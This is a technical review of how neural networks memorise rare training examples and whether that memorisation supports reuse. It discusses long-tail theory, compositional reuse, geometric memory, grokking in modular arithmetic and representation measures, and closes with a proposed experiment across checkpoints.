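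Maini and colleagues repeated their layer tests on naturally atypical pictures, without adding any wrong labels. They chose pictures that networks label correctly less than half the time when those pictures are left out of training. For a network that fits its training labels, this corresponds to a memorisation score above about 0.5. Again, no single layer stood out when they reset layers to earlier checkpoints. When they retrained one layer on the typical pictures alone, the network recovered all the atypical labels, whichever layer they retrained. Atypical pictures therefore seem even harder to assign to a layer than mislabelled ones. The selection mixes rare but valid pictures with natural labelling errors. The comparison of 5.1 with 15.7 neurons comes only from the deliberately mislabelled pictures.

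Memorisation is similarly spread out in networks trained without labels. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) studied self-supervised image networks, which learn features from unlabelled pictures, and found that they memorise atypical pictures more strongly than standard ones in all layers. Individual units differed, and those with the strongest memorisation responded to the most memorised pictures. This isn't memorisation in Feldman's sense, because there are no labels to fit, but it suggests that rare pictures can leave traces throughout a network even without labels.

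Recent papers still disagree on what a tail example is. *APEX* (2026) cites earlier findings that the tail contains both atypical but valid examples and noisy ones, that more data would resolve the uncertainty only about the valid ones, and that networks learn the two kinds differently. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines tail examples by how unusual they are, not by how rare their group is. In its mathematical model, each tail example has a unique noise pattern unrelated to its class's shared feature, and the network recognises the example by memorising that pattern. This model fits an outlier better than it fits the owl seen from behind, whose distinguishing features also appear in test pictures.

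A more direct test would use the high-influence pairs. It would train networks with and without the memorised owl picture and record the representations of that picture and its test partner at each layer. If the network fits the training owl through features that new owls share, including it in training should move both representations towards those of other birds. If only the training owl's representation moves, the network has fitted its label in a way that doesn't help with new owls. Feldman and Zhang published their influence estimates for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the pairs are already available.

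## Memorised items that are reused in new combinations

In Feldman's theorem, memorising the picture of an owl from behind helps only with other owls from behind. But many examples combine several elements, and a model that learned a rare element from one example might use it with elements that never appeared alongside it in training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, by Mo Zhou, Haoyang Ma and Rong Ge, proves that a linear model can do this and tests the idea on small image networks.

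### Learning a rare feature from one example

In the linear model, each example has $d$ possible features, and feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. A present feature takes the value +1 or −1 at random. The label is a weighted sum of the features, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the learner has to find the weights. The probabilities follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, so a few features appear often and most appear rarely or never.

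There are more features than training examples, so many sets of weights can fit the data equally well. The learner takes the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent reaches it when the weights start at zero.

Suppose a learner has to work out the prices of three items from shop receipts that give only totals. Several receipts list bread alone, for 2, so bread costs 2. One receipt lists bread and saffron for 7, so saffron costs 5. Another lists bread and vanilla for 5, so vanilla costs 3. The learner can now predict that saffron and vanilla together cost 8, although no receipt lists both. The learner has memorised the total on the saffron receipt, because without that receipt the minimum-norm solution would set saffron's price to zero and predict 2 for bread and saffron.

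Now suppose that saffron and vanilla appear on only one receipt, which lists both of them with bread for 10. The learner can work out that the two cost 8 together, but not what each costs. The minimum-norm solution splits the 8 equally, so the learner fits the receipt perfectly but predicts 6 for bread and saffron instead of 7. It has memorised the total in both cases, but it has learned a reusable price only in the first.

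The proof therefore needs most examples to contain at most one rare feature. Number the features from most to least common and call those after the $k$-th rare, with $k$ chosen so that feature $k$ appears about $\ln^2 d$ times in the $n$ training examples. Let $p_{>k}$ be the average number of rare features per example. Theorem 3 assumes that the labels have no noise and that $p_{>k}$ is below 1 by some fixed margin. With probability at least 0.99, all but a fraction of about $p_{>k}\ln^2 d$ of the features in the training data belong to a reusable set. For any group $\tilde F$ of features from that set,

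$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\tilde F}}\big[(\hat\beta^{\top}x-\beta^{*\top}x)^2\big]\;\lesssim\; p_{>k}+n\,p_k\,p_{>k}^2 .$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the learner's weights, $\beta^*$ is the true weights, and $\mathcal{D}_{\tilde F}$ is the usual distribution changed so that every test example contains all the features in $\tilde F$. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Ordinary test examples have the same bound, so combining rare features does not raise it. If $\alpha$ is above 1, both the bound and the fraction of features missed shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

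The proof follows the same steps as the receipts example. Examples with no rare features determine the common weights exactly, and each example with one rare feature then determines that feature's weight.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how restrictive the condition is. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, with about five features per example. They counted a feature as rare if it was expected to appear fewer than 10 times. By a rough calculation, with $\alpha = 2$ about 84% of examples contain no rare feature, 15% contain one and 1% contain more. With $\alpha = 1$, three quarters of examples contain at least two. The simulated errors were indeed higher at $\alpha = 1$.

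Feldman's Zipf calculations also use an exponent of 1. His frequencies are for whole groups, so the two models aren't directly comparable, but they are in tension. A heavier tail makes rare examples more valuable, but it also makes rare features more likely to appear in the same example, so their separate contributions are harder to work out.

### Noise and necessity

Label noise makes reuse less accurate. If the saffron receipt has a misprint, the whole error goes into the learned price of saffron. A predicted sum of $t$ features, each seen once in training, then has an expected squared error of about $t\sigma^2$. With a typical misprint of $\sigma = 0.5$, four such ingredients give a squared error of about 1. An ingredient on ten receipts adds about a tenth as much squared error as an ingredient on one.

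Theorem 5 in the revised version of the paper establishes this dependence up to a factor of $\ln d$. It requires a faster decay, with $\alpha$ above 2, so that almost certainly no training example contains two rare features. The case with $\alpha = 2$ does not meet this condition, since about 13 of its 1,000 examples contain at least two rare features.

These theorems bound the error of one learner that fits its data, but don't show that every other learner does worse. Still, Feldman's argument for necessity seems to apply to the receipts. If prices are unrelated to each other, a learner can get the price of saffron only from the saffron receipt, and if it ignores that receipt, it will misprice every basket containing saffron. The loss depends on how common saffron is across all baskets, not on how common any one combination is.

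Reuse can also reduce how much a learner has to memorise. A thousand rare ingredients form 499,500 pairs. If every pair were a separate group with an unrelated label, as in Feldman's model without features, the learner could only guess the label of a pair it had never met. If a pair's price is the sum of its ingredients' prices, a thousand receipts are enough to price every pair. This matters less on ordinary test data, because two rare features seldom occur together. Most of the benefit there comes from combining one rare feature with common ones. New combinations of rare features matter mainly when the test data differ from the training data.

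Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) report a related advantage in *The Power of Power Law*. On tasks that combine several skills, such as multi-step arithmetic, models trained on data with power-law frequencies did better than models trained on uniform data. They explain that a model first masters frequent combinations and then transfers that progress to rare skills. This resembles the order of the proof, where the common weights have to be known before a single example can reveal a rare one. But they compared training distributions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memorising any particular example.

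### Sums of pictures seen once

Zhou and colleagues also tested reuse in neural networks by training them to add the values of three pictures. Most of the pictures were MNIST handwritten digits, with low digits far more common than high ones. The other ten came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and each was assigned a different value from 0 to 9. Each of these ten appeared in only one of the 40,003 training sums. Every test sum contained two of them and an ordinary digit between 0 and 4, so the network had to combine the values of two pictures that had never appeared together in training.

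Three of the networks processed each picture separately with a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The "Sum" network added the three outputs, "Linear" combined the three sets of features with a trained linear layer, and "2-layer" combined them with a small trained network. The fourth, "Cross-channel", processed the three pictures together from the first layer, as if they were the colour channels of one image. The table gives the mean squared error with and without strong weight decay.

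| Network | Test, no decay | Training, no decay | Test, decay 0.5 | Training, decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.18 | 0.0004 | 2.87 | 0.025 |
| Linear | 0.17 | 0.0004 | 1.55 | 0.051 |
| 2-layer | 0.14 | 0.0010 | 0.64 | 0.026 |
| Cross-channel | 22.97 | 0.0023 | 23.65 | 0.038 |

The three networks that kept the pictures separate were typically off by about 0.4 without weight decay, and did much worse with it. Zhou and colleagues label the results with weight decay "No Memorization" and conclude that memorisation lets a network combine rare items.

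That label is too strong. If a network read the ordinary digit perfectly but knew nothing about the ten Omniglot pictures, its best guess for the sum of the rare pair would always be 9, the average over all 45 pairs, and its squared error would be about 14.7. The networks with weight decay had errors between 0.64 and 2.87, so they must have learned most of the information about the ten values. The experiment therefore compares accurate memorisation with less accurate memorisation. We can't tell from the average training loss how well the networks fitted the ten pictures, because these appear in at most ten of the 40,003 training sums.

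Weight decay also affects everything else the network learns, so its effect on the test loss may not come only from the rare pictures. Nor does the damage seem specific to combining two memorised pictures. In a follow-up experiment with ten Omniglot drawings for each value and only one drawing in each test sum, weight decay still raised the loss from between 0.07 and 0.12 to between 0.66 and 0.96. A cleaner test would keep the training method the same, remove one of the ten pictures from the training set, and measure the change in loss on every test sum that includes it.

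The Cross-channel network shows how much the results depend on architecture. It fitted its training data closely but did worse on the test sums than always guessing 9 would have. Perhaps it had learned the total for particular sets of three pictures without learning a separate value for each picture. The other networks' architectures almost forced them to learn separate values, and the Sum network also had addition built in.

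The test sums also contain the same ten Omniglot pictures as the training set. A program that looked up each picture's value in a table and added the values would therefore pass the test. The experiment shows that a network can reuse a memorised value in a new sum, but not that it has learned anything about the picture that would help with another drawing of the same character.

The experiment with a rare digit 9 partly fills this gap, because its test pictures were new drawings. As the number of 9s in training rose from 100 to 550, the test loss fell for the networks that processed pictures separately. Cross-channel again did much worse. But a digit with at least 100 training examples is far from a singleton, and the combinations were less novel than the paper suggests. It states that most of the test combinations would not appear in training, but by a rough calculation from its digit counts,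 ignoring picture order, about two thirds of the test sums used a combination that appeared in training when there were 100 nines, and about nine tenths did when there were 550.

Zhou, Ma and Ge accept that memorisation can also hurt composition, for instance if a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur with an unrelated one. The receipt with both saffron and vanilla is a mild case of the second problem.

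### Links stored as positions

In the digit sums, most of the networks had separate parts for recognising pictures and for combining them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues asked whether a sequence model can arrange memorised facts in a useful way without such separate parts. The facts were the links of a *path-star graph*, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from one central node. The model trained on every link in both directions. It also trained on finding the route from the centre to a given end node for some of the paths, and was tested on the remaining paths.

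The hardest part of the route is the first step away from the centre. A model that had only a table of links would have to find this step by working back from the end node, one link at a time. Learning this chain of lookups from the final answer alone should be very difficult, because a chain with one wrong step scores no better than a random guess. Yet on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, models trained on three quarters of the paths predicted the first step on the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. This worked for a transformer and for Mamba, a sequence model with a different design, even when the only training on routes was to predict the first step.

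The models' embeddings (the vectors that represent individual nodes) explain how this is possible. The first and last nodes of a path had more similar embeddings than nodes from different paths, although no training link joined them directly. A model can therefore find the first step by choosing the central node's neighbour that lies closest to the end node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of storage with two formulas for the score that a model gives to node $v$ after node $u$:

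$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v)\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v).$$

Associative memory stores the links in a matrix $W$, and its embeddings $\Phi$ are arbitrary. Geometric memory needs no such matrix because the embeddings themselves store the links. Real networks can mix the two.

In a control experiment, models trained only on the links developed the same arrangement. After further training on the first steps of some routes, they also did well on the routes they hadn't practised. Route training was therefore needed to teach the task but not to create the arrangement.

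Architecture also affects whether a model can reuse the links it has memorised. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, small models could still memorise all the links by using another layer as a lookup table, but models with frozen embeddings failed to learn the multi-step task. Two models that recall the same links equally well can therefore differ in whether they can use them in a multi-step task.

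### Explanations that fail

The experiment with links alone rules out the possibility that the geometry arises because the route task rewards it. A lack of room for a table doesn't explain the geometry either. The models had embeddings of about 400 dimensions, and earlier theory indicates that a layer of that width can store roughly $400^2$, or 160,000, associations, which is more than the graphs needed. The small models with frozen embeddings also show directly that a table could fit. The geometry appeared even without weight decay or dropout.

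On small graphs, a table was easier for gradient descent to reach than the geometry, since a table could form in two training steps and the geometry took about 100. The geometry is also not a much shorter description of the data. A path-star graph has about as many links as nodes, so listing the links takes about as much space as giving every node a position. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that the table is at most twice as complex as the geometry, by either of two measures.

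The analysis gets further with a two-layer model that has no room for an ordinary table. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of $A^{\ell}$ count the ways to get from one node to another in $\ell$ steps. For large $\ell$, they depend mostly on the eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues, which describe the graph's broad layout. Training kept vectors closely related to these and gradually filtered out the rest, even when the embeddings had more dimensions than the graph had nodes.

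This explains how training on single links can produce information about distant nodes, but not why a transformer learns a geometry when it could use a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the same tendency operates in transformers, mixed with some table-like storage, but they leave the question open.

A model that uses the geometry may infer links that don't exist from nearby positions, whereas a table returns exactly the links it contains. The experiments also used artificial graphs and models of modest size, and every link appeared regularly in training. They therefore show that memorised facts can support new answers, but they don't test what happens to a fact seen once.

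A small reproduction, Poveda's *Geometric Memory* (2026), gave mixed results. It found the geometry in models with trainable embeddings but not in models with frozen ones. Accuracy on a graph of 1,111 nodes was about 60%, compared with about 100% in the original. A larger run stopped about an eighth of the way through its planned training because the computing budget ran out. At that point, its accuracy was 100% on the training data and 0% on test paths. This is weak evidence against the accuracy claims, since the geometry and the ability to use it may form late in training.

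### Random facts and language models

Path-star graphs have a simple layout to discover, but when facts are assigned at random, one answer is almost no help in predicting another. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations such as birthplace or occupation.

A model can provably store all the answers about a subject in that subject's embedding and use a small network to select the answer to the question asked. The embedding needs a number of dimensions proportional to $R\log N$, for $R$ relations and $N$ subjects. Trained models used this kind of solution. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall when the embeddings were trained, but at least 512 were needed when they were frozen.

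To test whether the selecting network was reusable, Ravfogel and colleagues froze it, drew a new set of random facts and wrote the new answers into the embeddings. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining. The model can therefore reuse its way of reading facts, but each fact still takes up its own space, and the total number of parameters is similar to that of a table.

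Chaining such facts is harder, because to answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, a model has to combine two stored facts internally. For chains of $k$ questions, the proposed constructions need either a network whose width grows with $NR$ or embeddings whose size grows with $R^k$, and a lower bound shows that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. With 16 relations and three steps, $R^k$ is 4,096. If the model can write down each intermediate answer, it needs little more than it does for single questions. The path-star models avoided this growth, probably because all the nodes on a path can share one region of the embedding space. Entities linked by random relations cannot be grouped this way.

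Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linearly stored answers in five pretrained language models with up to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's representation of a subject to the direction for the correct answer in its output layer. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the maps ranked the right answer first 53 to 55% of the time in the three models tested. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18% of the time.

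This is weaker evidence than the experiments with random facts. Real facts are partly predictable, since a person's name can be a clue to their birthplace, so a map can succeed without reading out a memorised fact. The results are also correlational, and the researchers didn't test whether the models use these directions to answer.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested reuse in large language models more directly. They first trained the models to recite subject-answer pairs joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them on a small set of prompts that expressed the relation in ordinary language. The models could then apply the relation to other pairs they had learned only by rote. The result is only weak evidence about facts that appear once in a large training set, because rote learning depends on repetition and the fine-tuning taught the models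 what the pairs meant.

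## Whether geometry can separate memorisation from reusable structure

Grokking is the clearest case for treating memorisation and reusable structure as opposites. A network that groks fits its training set early and starts to generalise only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues found this in *Grokking* (2022) when they trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic operations. In one run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly rose for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to catch up.

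The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn how the numbers are related from the equations alone. In some networks that had learned modular addition, the output weights for the numbers lay on a circle. The circle was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

### How a circle replaces stored answers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network uses such circles. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then gives every candidate answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ a score of roughly

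$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

Each cosine is largest at the right answer, but on any one circle some wrong answer comes within 0.2% of the maximum, so the network combines several circles with different frequencies $k$. The main network used five, and no wrong answer is close to the maximum on all of them. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

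Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to follow the network through training. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the network starts using the circles to compute answers. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it stays low while the network relies on stored answers. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training sums. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining stored answers.

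The gap between training and test accuracy was high until about epoch 9,400 and then fell to about zero, as did the average memorisation score. For some 8,000 epochs, the network was already building the circles while the score stayed high. So even in grokking, a high memorisation score does not mean that reusable structure is absent.

### Why rare examples are different

In modular addition, one rule covers every input. Each number appears in about 68 of the training sums, so the answer to any one sum follows from the others. Once a network has learned the rule, it can discard its stored answers without losing accuracy.

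The other training pictures may not determine the label of the owl seen from behind. If weight decay removed what the network had learned from that picture, the network would have no rule to use instead, and its accuracy on new owls seen from behind would fall too. A network that has only memorised its sums has low test accuracy, so the stored answers are of little use for other sums. The owl's label, however, can help with similar owls as soon as the network has fitted it.

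A network can also fail to learn a rule that exists. Power and colleagues' networks memorised the training equations for $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97 but never learned the operation within the training budget, even with 95% of the table. For another operation, they found that when training on roughly 25 to 30% of the table, withholding one more percentage point increased the training time needed to generalise by 40 to 50%. Whether a network can do without stored answers therefore depends on the amount of data and training as well as on the task.

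Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the long delay before generalisation in tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. The delay is therefore a poor sign of whether the data have a simple rule.

### One network that learns both the rule and its exceptions

Power and colleagues also gave some training equations random answers. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, and up to 1,000 such exceptions did little harm to generalisation. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, examined how a network can memorise random answers and still learn the general rule. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the sums modulo 97 and gave 35% of those sums, or about 1,650, random answers. Without regularisation, the network fitted nearly all the training answers, including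 the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all the test sums correctly.

A known solution to modular addition uses neurons whose weights follow a regular wave across the numbers. Doshi and colleagues therefore measured how regular each neuron's weights were. If $\tilde u_j$ is the strength of frequency $j$ in a neuron's weight vector, the *inverse participation ratio* is

$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_j |\tilde u_j|^4}{\big(\sum_j |\tilde u_j|^2\big)^2}.$$

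The measure is high if a few frequencies dominate a neuron's weights and low if the weights are irregular. The neurons fell into a regular group and an irregular group. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons starting with the most irregular, the network reproduced fewer of the memorised wrong answers, while accuracy on test sums and correctly labelled training sums stayed high. When they started with the most regular, test accuracy fell and the network still gave the memorised wrong answers.

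This is good evidence that one network can store exceptions and a rule in largely separate neurons. But the method detects regular waves, and it identifies memorisation only because the researchers already knew that the rule produces them. If a small group of sums followed a second rule that needed irregular weights, the neurons for that rule would look like memorising neurons, even though they would help with new sums from the group.

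Strong enough weight decay kept the network from fitting the wrong answers, and the network then gave the correct answers for those training sums. This was possible because the correct answers follow from the rule. The result doesn't apply to a rare picture whose label can't be predicted from any other data.

### Wrong answers built on the right ones

Exceptions and rules don't always occupy separate parts of a network. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. The network learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never trained on their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after about step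 5,000.

After memorising wrong answers, the network often still computed the correct first digit in its earlier layers. Du and colleagues applied the output layer to the activations of earlier layers to see what the network would have answered at that point. At the second layer, it would have given the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. By the last layer, the memorised digit had replaced the correct one for almost all of these sums.

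In a second task, the network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong labels. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the activations, the memorised wrong answers became less likely, even though a memorised answer doesn't logically depend on who the mentor is. The effect was smaller than on new questions.

The difference from Doshi and colleagues' result may come from the architecture. A network with one hidden layer has to handle the rule and the exceptions side by side, whereas a deeper one can compute the correct answer first and change it later. In the deeper networks, disrupting the general computation would therefore also damage the memorised answers. The network uses reusable steps to produce these wrong answers, but the answers themselves are useless for other questions.

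### Two separate properties of a training example

An example's memorisation score concerns only the prediction for that example, whereas reuse depends on whether what the network learned from it helps with other inputs. The score can be high or low, with or without reuse.

| | What the network learned helps with other inputs | It helps with no other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| High memorisation score | The only training picture of an owl from behind, when it helps with new owls | A modular sum with a random answer |
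| Low memorisation score | A correct sum in a network that has grokked | A phone number copied into a hundred documents |

Removing one copy of the phone number hardly changes the model's answer, but the number doesn't help with any other question. The same can be true of the features that let Becker and colleagues identify single training pictures.

Feldman's assumptions imply a close link between a high memorisation score and reuse. If a singleton's group has perfect subpopulation coupling, a model trained with the singleton is as likely to be right on a new member of the group as on the singleton itself. A model trained without it has seen neither example, and both come from the same group, so on average it is again equally likely to be right on either. The singleton's average influence on new members therefore equals its average memorisation score. If the coupling is $\lambda_1$, the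 two averages differ by at most $1-\lambda_1$.

The high-influence pairs in image classifiers, and the reuse of rare features in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, are evidence that an example can have a high memorisation score and still help a network with other examples. The simplified picture of grokking leaves this case out, because a training sum starts with a high score and little use for other sums, and ends with a low score and a part in a general rule. It is therefore a poor guide to whether the owl's high score means that the network stored an isolated answer.

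### Clusters and neighbours

Researchers often describe representations by how tightly each class clusters. Late in training, the representations of a class's training images can shrink towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that this happened reliably on training data in many settings, but not on test data. Tighter training clusters sometimes accompanied worse test performance. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) also describes networks that all collapse on their training data but differ in test accuracy.

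If a class has collapsed completely, the owl from behind, the bird photographed through a cracked lens and the robin on a lawn all have the same representation. We then can't use the tightness of the class to tell a useful memorised picture from a useless one, or either from a picture that needed no memorising. The experiment with frozen last layers showed that training on a picture can make it easy to classify in the final representation.

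Neighbour overlap, the share of a picture's nearest neighbours that have its label, has the same problem if the network trained on the picture. In a network trained without the picture, it can indicate whether the other data predict the label, but it doesn't measure reuse. Testing for reuse requires checking whether training on the owl also changes the neighbours of new owls.

### Effective dimension in language models

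A third measure, effective dimension, estimates how many directions a set of representations really uses. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, one common version is

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Ten directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 10. If one direction holds 91% of the variance and nine others hold 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.6.

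*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked this measure during the training of OLMo and Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. While it grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came while it shrank. One could read a growing rank as a sign of memorisation and a shrinking one as a sign of generalisation.

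However, this study measures a very different kind of memorisation from Feldman's. Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those of a program that predicts the next token from the longest matching string in the training data. In 72% of cases the matching string was at most four tokens long, and strings that short tend to be common, so the measure mainly tracks frequent patterns.

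In a simplified model by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, a linear network with too few dimensions learns classes of unequal frequency. The common classes separate first, and the rare ones form their own clusters only in the last phase, as the rank falls. If language models behave similarly, they may learn many of their rare examples during the phase that looks like generalisation. However, this model is much simpler than a transformer, and the researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

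The same change in rank can also accompany different changes in behaviour. In later training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the rank. The model then solved more maths problems when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256, which suggests that its solutions had become less varied.

More recent measurements support the overall pattern but show that a single number can obscure differences between layers. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), a different measure of dimension also dropped, recovered and fell late in the training of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracked the rank while a language model learned to process time series. The average rank fell moderately, but the rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones.

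The rank is far too coarse a measure for a single rare example. Li, Agrawal and colleagues need about 10,000 samples to compute it. If one of those samples moved into its own direction and contributed an average share of the variance, the rank would rise by at most about 0.1%.

### Parallel difference vectors

Parallel difference vectors seem a more direct sign of reusable structure. If the step from "France" to "Paris" is the same as the step from "Spain" to "Madrid", the model appears to have a general way of getting from a country to its capital. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a looser version of this, in which one linear map plus a fixed shift leads from each subject to its answer. They fitted a map for each relation from eight examples and tested whether edits based on the map could change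 the model's answer to the one for another subject.

The maps worked well once the subjects and answers of a relation appeared together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. These thresholds held at every stage of training tested. The quality of the maps also helped to predict how often particular terms appeared in the training data, so the geometry carries some information about rarity.

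But a missing map doesn't show that the model stored its facts as isolated answers, since the relation may be too rare. A model can also memorise a fact when the relation has a good map. Suppose a single document names the capital of a small island. The name can't be inferred from other countries' capitals, so the fact would have a high memorisation score if the model learned it. The model could still place the island and its capital in the same relation as France and Paris, which might let it answer questions worded differently from the document. The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they don't show how often this happens with facts seen once.

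### Where researchers know the rule

The best evidence that geometry can separate memorisation from reusable structure comes from tasks with a known rule. In modular addition, researchers can use the rule to find the correct answer to every mislabelled sum and to decide which structure to look for. They can then remove that structure and check whether the network fails as predicted. Removing the circles had the predicted effect, and measures based on them showed progress long before test accuracy rose. A simpler measure, how strongly a few frequencies dominate the weights, rose sharply only in the final phase.

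*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since strengthened the explanation. It analyses how the regular features emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks, and uses this to explain how grokking unfolds.

Even in modular arithmetic, the right measure depends on the operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one frequency measure tracked grokking in addition and a different one tracked it in multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work which found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

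Doshi and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, helped the network ignore wrong answers but left the proportion of irregular neurons about the same. The network had learned to reduce these neurons' output, so counting them would overstate how much it memorised. Nanda and colleagues note that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. The measures are derived from a known rule, and nobody has such a rule for photographs of birds.

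### A test across checkpoints

When the rule is unknown, geometry needs to be combined with experiments that change the training data. The following test is a proposal based on the evidence above, not a published experiment.

The experiment would start with a rare training picture that has a high memorisation score, such as the owl seen from behind. Researchers would train 400 networks with the picture and 400 without it, saving each network at many points in training. For a single test picture, the difference in accuracy between the two sets would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.035, so an influence of 0.15 would be clear. Two controls would repeat the experiment, one with the owl mislabelled as a fish and the other with a typical robin in its place.

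The many saved checkpoints matter because the influence of one example on another can change during training, and a measurement at the end could miss those changes. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) predicted that this influence can peak sharply or change sign, and observed such changes in a small model and in language models.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure accuracy on the training owl, on newly collected photographs of owls from behind, and on new combinations. If the training owl sits on a branch at dusk, a new combination might be an owl from behind in snow, provided that snow appears in other training pictures. The new photographs should exclude near-duplicates of the training picture, because they could make a narrow match look like a general feature.

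Researchers would also measure how far the training owl and the new owls are from the other birds at each layer. This would show whether the new owls move with the training owl, follow much later, as in grokking, or stay where they were. Distances within one network are safer to compare than raw coordinates, because two networks can represent the same information along different axes.

Finally, the researchers should switch off the neurons or directions that seem responsible and measure accuracy again. They should choose these using the training owl and some of the new photographs, then test on the rest. The table gives the expected results.

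| What the component holds | Training owl | Similar new owls | New combinations | Other birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer for one picture | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A match to the whole scene | Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A feature of owls from behind | Falls | Falls | Falls | Nearly unchanged |
| A feature common to many birds | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

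The memorisation score could be equally high in the first three cases. In the last case, it could be high if the network learned to recognise that feature in owls only from this picture.

Switching off a component can give misleading results in two ways. If accuracy doesn't change, another part of the network may hold the same information, as happened with most single layers in Maini and colleagues' experiments. If accuracy falls everywhere, the component may be important for all pictures, much as removing weights from language models damaged both arithmetic and recitation. Switching off random components of the same size would help identify the second problem.

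The digit sums from *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* would be an easier place to start, because researchers already know which characters are rare and can supply new drawings and new sums for each one. A test on photographs would have to cover several hundred memorised pictures chosen at random. High-influence pairs alone would be a biased sample, because the search that found them selected pictures that help with the test set.
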